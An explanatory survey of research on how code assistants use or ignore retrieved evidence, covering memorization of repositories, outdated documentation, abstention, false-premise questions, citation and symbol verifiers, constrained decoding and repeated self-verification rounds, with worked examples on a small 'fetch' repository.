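A model may have the right text in its context and still answer from its training data. For example, an assistant with the documentation for urllib3 2.0 in its context might still write the removed parameter `method_whitelist`.

*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model solved a set of programming tasks, then received each task again with a statement that a function or operator in its own solution was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models usually kept using it. When the prompt also named a replacement function, the largest model was the most likely to use both the old function and the new one.

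The researchers had made up these statements, so a model that ignored them could still produce working code. Some were also hard to believe, since Python is very unlikely to deprecate a basic operator, and the models followed those least often. The test therefore shows that small models often disregard the prompt, but not that they would disregard a credible one.

Bae and colleagues also gave the models false statements about capital cities and Olympic winners. The models mostly answered from memory about capitals but followed the prompt about Olympic winners, which probably appear much less often in training data. If code works the same way, models should be more likely to answer from memory instead of the retrieved code when the question is about a famous library than when it is about a private function.

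In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real updates to Python libraries from after December 2023 and asked 11 older models to write examples using the updated functions. With only a short description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it in 74.6% of examples, and 42.6% of those examples ran. With full documentation, 66.4% ran.

Memory of older versions explains only some of these failures. When models failed to adopt a change, they left it out in 42.1% of cases and used the old interface in 16.4%. Also, 97 of the 270 updates introduced new functions, so the models had no earlier version to remember. Prompting the models to reason about the documentation or to check their code against it raised the share of runnable examples by about 11%, and checking helped more.

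### When memory supplies the right answer

A failed search can also go unnoticed because the model answers correctly from memory. StackRepoQA suggests that this happened often. Without retrieval, Claude averaged 6.59 on questions asked before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, while GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers repeated the accepted Stack Overflow answer almost word for word, including one about the testing tool WireMock that used the same distinctive phrase, "Stateful Behaviour".

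The drop is statistically significant for both models, but the overall averages imply that only about 4% of the questions, or roughly 20 at most, came after the cutoff. Those questions may also have been harder for other reasons, such as covering newer features.

Retrieval did not make up for the missing memory. It added 0.41 points to Claude's average on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The table gives the scores for all questions about the matched project.

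| Model answering | Judge | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.88 | 6.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.45 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.77 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.08 | 5.61 |

GPT-4o scored lower with retrieval no matter which model judged the answers. Alebachew and colleagues suggest that Claude was better at using the graph, which required writing database queries. The retrieval setup also passed each question through several agents, and those handovers may have lowered GPT-4o's score.

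The paper gives two different averages for Claude with retrieval, 6.95 in a table and 6.07 in the text. Claude averaged 6.54 without retrieval, so 6.07 would mean that retrieval made it worse. The higher figure is probably correct, since it is the average of the two judges' scores. For mismatched questions, Claude's average with retrieval also varies, from 6.20 according to the two judges' scores to 5.43 elsewhere in the paper.

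Alebachew and colleagues conclude that Claude did better from memory alone (6.54) than from retrieved code alone (6.11). This conclusion is doubtful because the first score is an average from two judges and the second seems to come from only one. If that judge was Claude, the 6.11 should be compared with the 5.88 that Claude gave to answers from memory, in which case retrieved code scored higher.

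### Familiar repositories in disguise

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised well-known repositories without changing what the code did. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from popular Python projects. Before seeing any files, the models could recall specific details of more than 65% of the tasks, such as which file needed changing.

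For each task, the researchers reworded the problem, renamed the project's files and identifiers (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. The agent saw only the new names, and software translated the names in its commands back to the originals.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, all four changes | Solved, renaming only |
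|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | not tested |

The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of memorization, which may explain its larger drop. For the other three models, renaming did more harm than any other single change. Agents also had to search much more. In one repair to the web framework Django, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix.

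The effect on questions was smaller. On 144 SWE-QA questions about three repositories, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 0.6 points but took 43% more actions.

Renaming removes meaning as well as familiarity. A reader can guess from the word "query" in `QuerySet` that the class involves a database, while "ledger" suggests accounting. An agent that had never seen Django might therefore also find the disguised version harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 repair tasks created after its release. It solved 17.3% of them both with and without the changes. This supports the memorization explanation only weakly, because the model solved about 19 tasks, and a loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench would have been only four or five.

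*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no clear advantage from memorization. It tested for memorization by giving models the first 40% of a section of a code change and checking whether they could continue it almost word for word. By this test, three Claude models had memorized parts of the repositories, but no model with at least ten memorized repositories solved measurably more tasks in those repositories than in the others.

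The disguised repositories show that agents rely on familiar names, especially to find code. But the disguise left the code's behaviour unchanged, so this isn't evidence that an agent will contradict a file it has read. A direct test would change what a well-known function does and then ask the agent about it.

### The evidence is outdated or misleading

An assistant that trusts the example repository's outdated README will tell the developer that `fetch` retries refused connections, and can cite an actual sentence from the README as support.

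A sufficiency check would not catch this error. Joren and colleagues count context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a wrong one, so the README alone passes. If the assistant also retrieves `net/fetch.py`, the context becomes contradictory, and the check can detect a problem. The assistant should then base its answer on the code and tell the developer that the README contradicts it.

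Relying on the code fails if the retrieved copy is out of date. Suppose line 11 used to be `except OSError`, which catches both timeouts and refused connections, and the index still holds that version. The assistant will read the old code correctly but give a false answer, and the README will appear to confirm it.

Comments can mislead a model too. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) gave bug-fixing models comments generated from the faulty code. The comments did not help and could make the models less likely to find the fix, because they reinforced the faulty behaviour. In one case, the model fixed the bug after the researchers removed the misleading part of a comment.

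Outdated evidence is harder to notice than missing evidence. A deleted file or a renamed function often causes an error, but a changed value may not. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, propose storing each claim with a hash of the code that supports it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it almost always changes if the text does. In the example repository, the method would work like this:

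1. The assistant reads the old version of `fetch` and records that it retries on any network error, along with a hash of the function.
2. A developer narrows line 11 so that it catches only timeouts.
3. Before reusing the claim, the software computes the hash again and finds that it has changed.
4. The software withdraws the claim, and the assistant has to read the function again.

Hashing whole files would raise too many false alarms. In the test repositories, with 96 behaviours each, a file-level check marked about 88 as suspect after an update that affected only about 17. Hsu and colleagues therefore hash the specific values and pieces of logic that each behaviour uses.

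They tested the method on seven of these generated repositories. An update changed some of the code and withheld some of the new content. Agents then had to decide which earlier claims were unaffected, which were affected and which they could no longer settle. Anthropic's smaller Haiku model did better with the hashes than with ordinary notes or no notes in all seven repositories (p = 0.0156, the lowest value possible for this test with seven pairs). The larger Sonnet model got everything right with the hashes but often did so without them too, so the comparison was inconclusive.

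Comparing hashes only shows whether evidence has changed since the assistant read it. The README's sentence was already wrong then and has stayed the same, so its hash still matches and the error goes undetected.

### Nothing relevant was found

When a search returns nothing useful, the model should abstain or say what is missing, but retrieval can make it less likely to do either. Joren and colleagues tested several models on three sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved text, and reported how often three of the models abstained.

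| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because retrieval lets a model answer questions it otherwise could not. The researchers therefore separated the questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge sufficiency, after it had agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. When the text was insufficient, models abstained more often than when it was sufficient, but still gave many wrong answers.

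The clearest figures are for Gemma, a smaller open model. Rashtchian and Juan, two of the study's researchers, report that its share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that having any context makes a model more confident. But questions for which a search finds too little could also be harder than average, which may explain part of the rise.

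An assistant that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. The larger models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they remembered the answer, and sometimes the text supplied a missing piece. They could also guess, which works about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Whether `fetch` retries is a yes-or-no question, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the assistant found the code.

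Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model used these two signals to predict the risk of a wrong answer, and the system abstained if that risk was too high. The result is described by its coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and its selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). If a system answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 80%.

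The combined method raised selective accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over confidence alone at some levels of coverage, but it made no difference for Gemma on the hardest set of questions. In the same study, models trained on examples with "I don't know" as the answer still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. All of these models date from 2024, and none of the questions were about code.

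### False premises about code

A sufficiency check can also fail if the question supplies a false fact. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem in which a man sells 14 items at an unstated price. The model replied that it could not work out the total in dollars when the question mentioned where he was born, but it answered $42 when the question falsely stated that he sold each item for $3.

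The same could happen with code. Suppose a developer asks, "Given that `RetryPolicy` waits two seconds between attempts, how long does `fetch` wait in total?" If `fetch` makes three attempts, the model may count two waits and answer four seconds. But `RetryPolicy` does not exist, and `fetch` does not wait at all. The question seems to contain everything needed to answer it, so the model sees no obvious missing information.

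In the largest relevant test on code, Dasu and colleagues gave models 270 impossible requests. The models fabricated an answer 54% of the time, refused 31% of the time, and otherwise gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The best model, MiniMax-M3, fabricated on 23% of the requests, and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%. Reasoning before answering did not guarantee more refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, fabricated on 68% of the requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which does not reason first.

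The models could probably have refused more often without becoming too cautious, since they wrongly refused one of 1,547 matched requests that had real solutions. But they were answering from memory, so the results don't show how often they would accept a false premise if they could check it.

No published test appears to include false-premise questions about a repository that the model can search. SWE-QA, Code-QA-Bench and RepoEviQA all base their questions on code that exists. Agent Retrieval Bench includes searches with no relevant file, but it scores the files returned, not the answer. Joren and colleagues left out the false-premise questions from one of their datasets. A good test would pair each question about an invented class with one about a real class in the same repository, so that a model could not score well by always answering that the class doesn't exist.

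### Why a failed search does not prove absence

Searching for a name can show that the name is missing, but not that the feature is. In the example repository, a grep search for "retry" finds nothing in `net/fetch.py` or `jobs/sync.py`. It also misses the README's sentence, which uses "retries". The project retries in two places, so an assistant that concluded from this search that it has no retry feature would be wrong.

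Even an exact search for a class name can miss a class that exists. Finding no `RetryPolicy` in the searched files shows only that those files do not contain that text. The class could be in an installed library, in a folder the search skips, or in code the build process generates. A program can also construct a name while it runs, so the full name never appears in the source.

A failed search is still evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a feature exists, and a search would find it 80% of the time if it did. After a failed search, the chance that the feature exists is

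(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

After a second independent failure with the same success rate, it falls to about 4%. But repeated searches are rarely independent. If an agent tries "retry", "retries" and "RetryPolicy", all three will miss code that uses only the word `attempts`. A search for callers of `fetch` is more useful because it does not depend on the same wording.

The assistant can more easily establish that something is absent from a small area of code that it can read in full. It can confirm that `fetch` contains no logging statement by reading only ten lines, but to confirm that nothing in a large project logs download failures, it would have to follow every caller and any general error handler.

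The assistant therefore needs an option besides "yes" and "no". Hsu and colleagues gave their agents the label "unprovable" for claims that depended on withheld content, and no agent invented that content in any of the 42 sessions. The experiment had no version without the label, so it cannot show that the label prevented the invention. For the example repository, an assistant that had searched only for the name could answer, "I found no class called `RetryPolicy` in the project's files. I have not checked its installed libraries."

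## What can automatic checks of names and citations catch?

A verifier is any program or model that checks a draft answer's claims against evidence. The simplest kind is a program that looks up the files, lines, quotations and names in the draft without using a language model. It gives the same result every time. It will catch the invented class `RetryPolicy` but pass the claim that `fetch` retries on every network error.

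### Five checks on the example repository

Suppose the search has returned one chunk, lines 4–13 of `net/fetch.py`, and the assistant has to cite a file and a range of lines as evidence. The verifier can run these checks:

1. **The file and lines exist.** `net/fetch.py` ends at line 13, so a citation of lines 30–34 fails.
2. **The cited lines overlap the retrieved code.** If the answer cites lines *a* to *b*, and a retrieved chunk of the same file runs from line *c* to line *d*, the number of shared lines is max(0, min(b, d) − max(a, c) + 1). The citation passes if this is at least 1. Lines 4–6 share three lines with the chunk and pass.
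3. **The quotation is verbatim.** The text `except TimeoutError:` is in the file, but `except OSError:` is not.
4. **The name is in the symbol table.** This table lists the identifiers that the project and its libraries define. `RetryPolicy` is missing from it.
5. **The object has the method.** An answer might say that `fetch` downloads the page by calling `conn.read()`. The name `read` is in the symbol table, because Python's `HTTPResponse` class has a method called that. But `conn` is an `HTTPConnection`, which does not.

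The overlap test is lenient. A citation of lines 13–500 shares one line with the chunk, so it passes unless the verifier also checks where the file ends. A stricter test would require the whole cited range to lie inside the chunk.

The table shows what happens to faulty answers about the example repository when the verifier runs all five checks.

| Faulty answer | Result |
|---|---|
| `RetryPolicy` sets the wait between attempts | Caught: no such name |
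| The retry code is at lines 30–34 | Caught: no such lines |
| `fetch` calls `conn.read()` | Caught: wrong type of object |
| `fetch` does not retry refused connections, citing lines 4–6 | Passes, although those lines are irrelevant |
| `fetch` retries on every network error, citing lines 4–13 | Passes |
| The same claim, quoting the README | Passes: the quotation is verbatim |
| `fetch` logs each failure | Passes |
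| `fetch` retries three times after a timeout | Passes |
| Nothing in the project retries a refused connection | Passes |

The verifier could reject the last three answers for having no citation, but they would pass if the assistant cited lines 4–13 in each.

### Real quotations of the wrong code

A quotation check is useful because models sometimes invent the code they quote. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) scores 3D worlds that models write as programs. A model acting as judge has to quote the lines that build each feature. Before Bakshi added a check on these quotations, the judge quoted a plausible line for adding a palm tree, but the line was not in the file.

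Models also copy real code imperfectly, so Bakshi's check tolerates some mistakes. It ignores spacing, accepts a quotation if at least 80% of its lines match, and accepts a line with a garbled ending if the first 85% is verbatim. This tolerance would be risky for questions about behaviour. Suppose an answer quotes lines 7–11 of `net/fetch.py` but changes the last one to `except OSError:`. Four of the five lines match, so the quotation passes at exactly 80%, even though the altered line determines the answer. Bakshi's method of repairing bad quotations is safer because the model chooses line numbers and the software copies the text.

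A quotation can be verbatim and still come from code that never runs. Bakshi removed five features from one of the worlds. He deleted the code for one and left the code for the other four in the file, either in functions that nothing called or behind a condition that was always false. A judge that relied only on the code rejected the deleted feature but gave full credit for the other four. An assistant could make the same mistake by quoting an old function that nothing in the repository calls.

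### Arafat's test of citation checking

Arafat (2025) built the overlap test into a system that answers questions about Python repositories. The system retrieved code using BM25 and embeddings, then added files linked to the top results by import statements. It told the model to cite at least one file and line range, extracted the citations and tested whether they overlapped the retrieved chunks. The evaluation used six models of roughly 4 to 13 billion parameters and 180 questions about 30 repositories. Some questions came from templates and others from GitHub discussions that mentioned particular files or lines.

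| Search method | Citation accuracy | Retrieved chunks that were relevant | Relevant chunks retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 74% | 89% | 61% |
| Embeddings | 78% | 72% | 85% |
| Both | 92% | 87% | 91% |

Of the 180 questions, 112 needed evidence from more than one file. Following import links raised the share of these with complete citations from 58% to 82%. In one example, the search found the code in the library Werkzeug that matches web addresses, but ranked the file defining its errors 18th. The import link added 0.25 to that file's score of 0.43, for a total of 0.68. Arafat reports that this moved the file to third place, although five other files in the example had higher scores.

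The paper also claims "zero hallucinations", which its results do not support. Its "citation accuracy" is the share of answers with at least one valid citation, so an answer with one valid citation and four invented ones would count as accurate. If a model gives no citation, the system adds the location of the highest-ranked chunk, which always passes the overlap test because it is part of the retrieved code.

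The system supplied the citation in 32% of the answers that had a valid one, so the models themselves gave a valid citation in only about 63% of all answers (0.92 × 0.68). A separate breakdown by model implies a higher average of 75.5% and shows hallucination rates from 2% for DeepSeek-Coder to 19% for Mistral 7B. Given these rates, "zero" can mean at most that the system flagged every citation of code it had not retrieved.

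It is also unclear why better search should raise citation accuracy, since a model passes the test by citing any chunk the search returned, even an irrelevant one. Perhaps models that receive unhelpful code are more likely to cite files from their training data.

Most importantly, an overlap does not show that the cited lines support the sentence. Arafat concedes that a model may cite appropriate code and misinterpret it. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination in longer conversations, scores whether a cited source exists separately from whether it supports the claim. For legal citations, the support score is positive only if the source explicitly supports every part of the claim. Under these rules, the claim that `fetch` retries on every network error, with a citation of lines 4–13, would pass on existence and fail on support.

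A smaller test by Arafat gives better evidence. On 30 questions about Flask and Werkzeug, all 156 citations passed the overlap test, and a manual review also found the explanations accurate. ChatGPT, without access to the code, cited missing files or wrong lines in 14 of its 30 answers. But Flask and Werkzeug are well documented, and 30 questions are too few to rule out occasional errors.

Arafat also had five developers answer questions. They took an average of 6.8 minutes with their usual tools and 2.7 minutes with the system. They used their own tools first and then repeated the questions with the system, so some of the time saved probably came from already knowing the code.

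### Finding names in prose

A program has to find the names in an answer before it can look them up, and words such as "list" and "while" can be either code or ordinary English. To separate the two, Maharaj and colleagues had a language model pick out the names in summaries of Java code. They matched these against the names a parser found in the code. Depending on which of seven models wrote the summaries, between 8.7% and 19.6% of the names had no match.

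Some of the unmatched names were accurate, because a summary had restated the code in a longer form. The method could also miss a name that a summary had reworded, such as "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`. A name can also match by coincidence. One summary described `int16` as a data type. Java has no such type, but the name matched because the code had a method called `int16`.

An assistant can avoid some of these problems by marking every identifier as code, as most already do. This makes names easier to find but does not help check how they are described. Java experts judged only 3% of 9,933 such descriptions incorrect, but 32% of the 411 summaries contained at least one incorrect description.

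### Methods that belong to another type

Checking names against a single list would not catch `conn.read()`, so *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of invented symbol. An atomic hallucination is a class, constant or similar symbol that does not exist at all. A scope-bound hallucination is a method that the object's type does not have, even if another type does.

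Their tool checks code that models have rewritten to replace outdated Android functions. It builds its symbol table from Android's official specification, and for each class it lists both the class's own methods and those it inherits. It then works through a chain of calls from left to right. For `conn.getresponse().read()` in the example repository, the same method would work like this:

1. Line 8 assigns an `HTTPConnection` to `conn`, so the current type is `HTTPConnection`.
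2. That class has a method called `getresponse`, which returns an `HTTPResponse`. This becomes the current type.
3. `HTTPResponse` has a method called `read`, so the chain passes.

With `conn.read()`, the program looks for `read` in `HTTPConnection`, does not find it and reports an error.

The researchers had two open models make 51 replacements each. Together, the models produced 80 invented symbols, 53 of them scope-bound. A replacement could contain an invented symbol and still closely match the correct code, with a similarity score as high as 0.96 out of 1.

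| Model | Invalid replacements | With invented symbols | Caught by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 | 26 | 19 |
| Codestral 22B | 36 | 21 | 19 |

The last column follows from the tool's recall, which was 0.73 for Qwen2.5 and 0.90 for Codestral. The tool raised no false alarms. The researchers also tried GPT-5 mini as a judge, but a third to a half of its reports were wrong. The tool missed 30 of the 68 invalid replacements. Nine of the 30 contained invented symbols, mostly wrong argument types or badly formed callbacks (functions that other code calls later). The other 21 had faults the tool was not designed to find, such as a real constant used in the wrong place.

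The verifier has to check parameter names separately, by comparing each named argument with the function's definition. An answer may tell a developer to call `fetch(url, retries=5)` when the parameter is called `attempts`. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* that invented parameters like this get past linters, which check code for common faults, and cause failures when the program runs.

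### How much static analysis can detect and repair

Static analysis examines code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how many nonexistent library features it finds in Python programs written by six models, including Claude 3, GPT-4 and Qwen3 8B. The models used nonexistent features in 8.1–40% of their responses. The researchers tested Mypy and Pyright, two common programs that check whether values have the right types, and a set of rules they built from library documentation.

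These methods flagged 14–85% of the hallucinations, depending on the model, tool and benchmark. A tool may flag a faulty program for the wrong reason, so the researchers examined 200 failures from each of three benchmarks by hand. The table shows how Mypy and Pyright performed together, and how many of the failures the researchers thought static analysis could ever catch.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
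|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The difference between the first two columns matters for correcting answers, because a flag raised for the wrong reason can lead the assistant to change a true claim and keep the false one. The gap between the last two columns comes mainly from code in which types are hard to follow. In the data library pandas, for example, the same operation can return one type of object for one column and a different type for two. Unclear tasks account for part of the remainder. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the apparent hallucinations arose because the task did not make clear what kind of input or output was required.

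Detecting an error did little to help repair it. The researchers asked o3-mini to repair the failed programs, with or without a tool's report. On DS-1000, 47.7% of GPT-4's programs were correct before repair, 48.7% after repair with Pyright's report, and 49.3% after repair without a report. On ODEX, repair with Pyright's report raised the share of remaining errors that involved invented features for five of the six models. Repair may not have introduced new inventions, since the share also rises when repair removes other errors faster.

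These programs were complete, but an answer to a question usually contains single names and short excerpts, so a type checker has much less code to analyze.

### Blocking invented names as the model writes

A verifier finds an invented name after the model has written it, while constrained decoding prevents invented names by blocking any token that could not continue a valid name.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, used this method to fill in missing method calls in Java projects. In one example, the correct continuation of `reaction.` was `willReact()`, but a model that had received similar code from the project wrote the nonexistent `getReact()`. Their system works as follows:

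1. A program analyses the project and lists the methods available at that point, such as `getCurrentActivity`, `setCurrentActivity`, `setReact` and `willReact`.
2. It splits the names into tokens and arranges them in a prefix tree, in which names with the same beginning share a branch. Here the first branches are `get`, `set` and `will`.
3. At each step, the software blocks every token that is not on the next branch of the tree, and the model takes the most likely token that remains.
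4. A similar rule for brackets blocks arguments if the method takes none, and requires them if it takes some.

Suppose the model gives `is` a probability of 40%, `get` 30%, `will` 10% and `set` 5%, with the rest spread over other tokens. The software blocks `is` because no valid name begins with it. The model then picks `get`, and if `getCurrentActivity` is the only method on that branch, it has to complete that name, which is a real method but the wrong one to call. The constraint can't prevent this error alone, so the system also adds outlines of related files and the functions the code calls to the prompt. With these, the model gave `will` a probability of about 99%.

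The researchers tested six models, with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, on 416 missing calls from 98 projects. The table shows the six models' average results on the 221 calls that came early in a function.

| Method | Calls counted as hallucinated | Exactly correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 69.7% | 25.4% |
| Similar code from the project added | 55.9% | 38.5% |
| Project outline and constrained decoding | 17.3% | 76.2% |

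Most of the improvement came from the project outline. Adding the constraint to the full outline lowered the hallucination rate by another 11.5 percentage points. But in an earlier trial on one of Huawei's internal projects, four models still hallucinated 44% of calls to the project's own methods, even though the prompt included the valid ones.

Some hallucinations remain even when the software blocks invalid names, probably because of how Chen and colleagues count them. For each model and method, the hallucination rate and the share of calls with the correct name add up to slightly more than 100%, so the count apparently includes calls to real methods that were wrong for the task.

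Miranda-Pena and colleagues had less success when they constrained three small models with rules built from library documentation. On ODEX, all three used fewer invented features, but on DS-1000 the rate for Gemma 2 2B rose from 10.4% to 12.6%. The share of correct programs also often fell. In one case, the constraint kept a model from inventing a parameter for a plotting function, but the model still drew the wrong plot. The method also added about 12 seconds to an average response of 22 seconds, whereas the system for Java calls added about 0.02 seconds.

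Constrained decoding is harder to apply to answers in prose. In the Java test, the position of the method name was known, but a prose answer can mention a name anywhere. Constrained decoding also requires control over the model's choice of tokens, which companies that offer models over the internet may not allow. And an assistant restricted to existing names could not tell a developer, "There is no class called `RetryPolicy`." A symbol check after writing would flag the name in that sentence even though the sentence is true.

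### Real names that the index misses

Symbol checks rely on a complete table. If the table lacks a real name, the verifier will report a true claim as fabricated. For example, the rules that Miranda-Pena and colleagues built from documentation rejected `tf.int32`, a real data type in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the source descriptions did not list it.

Like a text search, the table can miss some names, such as those that a program creates while it runs or that the build process generates. Suppose the example project had a class that read a list of actions from a configuration file and created a method for each, such as `retry_upload`. The method would work, but a parser would find no definition of it. In languages such as C and Rust, some functions appear only after the compiler expands the macros that produce them.

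Some indexes deliberately leave out code. Arafat's, for example, excludes tests, documentation and copies of outside libraries. That makes searches cleaner, but a correct answer about a function used only in tests could fail the citation check. Narrow chunks can also cause false alarms. In a manual review of 32 flagged answers, Arafat found one whose citation narrowly missed the retrieved chunk because of where the system had cut the file.

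Even a small gap in the table can make many of the verifier's warnings false, because most names in an answer are real. Suppose an answer contains 20 names, one of them invented, and the table lacks 5% of the names that exist. The verifier will flag the invented name and, on average, 0.95 of the 19 real ones (19 × 0.05), so nearly half of its warnings will be false. If the table lacks only 1% of real names, about 16% of the warnings will be false.

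The table also has to match the project's version of each library. A table that covers every version would accept the removed parameter `method_whitelist` in an answer about urllib3 2.0, and a table built from the newest release would reject the parameter in a project that still uses an older version.

A verifier can reduce false alarms by searching the full text of the project and its installed libraries before it reports a name as missing. If it cannot determine an object's type, it should mark the method as unresolved so that the assistant can look for the code that creates the object.

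## What do repeated verification rounds catch, and what do they miss?

In a verification round, a verifier checks a draft's claims and corrects the draft. An assistant can run several rounds before it shows the answer. A verifier that only looks up names in a symbol table will accept the false claim that `fetch` retries on every network error, because the function exists. A language model can reject the claim by comparing it with line 11 of `net/fetch.py`.

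### How the loop works

1. The verifier splits the draft into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own.
2. It gathers evidence for each claim, such as the function that the claim describes.
3. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. It corrects the contradicted claims, and deletes the open ones or marks them as unconfirmed.
5. It repeats these steps on the new draft until a round changes nothing or the loop reaches a set limit.

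Suppose a draft states that `fetch` makes up to three attempts, retries on every network error and logs each failure. The first round keeps the claim about three attempts, changes the claim about retries to "retries only on timeouts" and deletes the claim about logging. While rewriting, the model adds a false claim that nothing in the project retries a refused connection. The second round searches for callers of `fetch`, finds that the sync job retries refused connections and corrects the claim. The third round changes nothing, so the loop stops. If the loop had been limited to one round, the developer would have seen the new error.

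The loop checks only what the draft states, so it would not notice that a draft had left out the sync job.

The results also depend on who does the checking:

| Verifier | Why an error can survive |
|---|---|
| The same model, rereading its draft | The model tends to repeat what is already in its context |
| The same model, without the draft | It has the same model memory |
| A different model | It may have learned the same mistake from similar training data |
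| A model that searches the code again | The search can miss a file, or the model can misread it |

### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Suppose a draft has 20 claims, 4 of them false, and a verifier deletes every claim it flags. Each round, it flags 60% of the remaining false claims and 10% of the remaining true ones. These rates are made up. The table shows the average number of claims left, first if the verifier can catch any of the four false claims, and then if two of them rest on a misconception it shares.

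| Rounds | True claims | False claims | Share false | False claims, two shared | Share false, two shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0% | 4.0 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 2.8 | 16.3% |
| 2 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 4.7% | 2.3 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 2.1% | 2.1 | 15.4% |
| 4 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.1 | 16.3% |

In the first case, two rounds cut the false share from 20% to 4.7%, but the answer also loses three true claims. Each round multiplies the ratio of false to true claims by

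(1 − c) / (1 − s)

where c is the share of false claims that the verifier catches and s is the share of true claims that it strikes. Here the factor is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. A round helps only if c is greater than s. If they are equal, the answer gets shorter without becoming more accurate.

In the second case, the draft might make two claims based on the assumption that any function with an `attempts` parameter retries on every network error. A verifier that makes the same assumption never catches them. After two rounds, 15% of the remaining claims are false. Further rounds raise that share because they keep removing true claims, and almost no false claims remain apart from those two.

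The table also treats each round as independent. A real verifier that has accepted a claim will probably accept it again on the same evidence, so later rounds would catch fewer false claims and wrongly remove fewer true ones than the table shows.

Replacing claims instead of deleting them keeps the answer complete, but some replacements will be false. If 20% of the replacements are false, the draft keeps its 20 claims and the false share falls from 20% to 12%, 8% and then 6% over three rounds. It never drops below 4%, because at that level each round adds as many false claims as it removes. The loop may never reach a round that changes nothing, so it needs a limit on the number of rounds.

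### Rereading an answer without new evidence

Early experiments found that models often made their answers worse by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds, with no outside information. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

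| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

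In the last column, the researchers used the known solutions to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had also used known solutions this way. An assistant answering a developer's question has no known solution to check against.

Without labels showing which answers were correct, the models could not reliably judge their own answers, and GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The wording of the prompt may have contributed. In a GSM8K example, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200.

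Review can also add little accuracy when a model is usually right. GPT-4 initially got 4.5% of the mathematics problems wrong. If a review makes 5% of its correct answers wrong, accuracy falls by 4.8 percentage points, more than it could rise by fixing every error.

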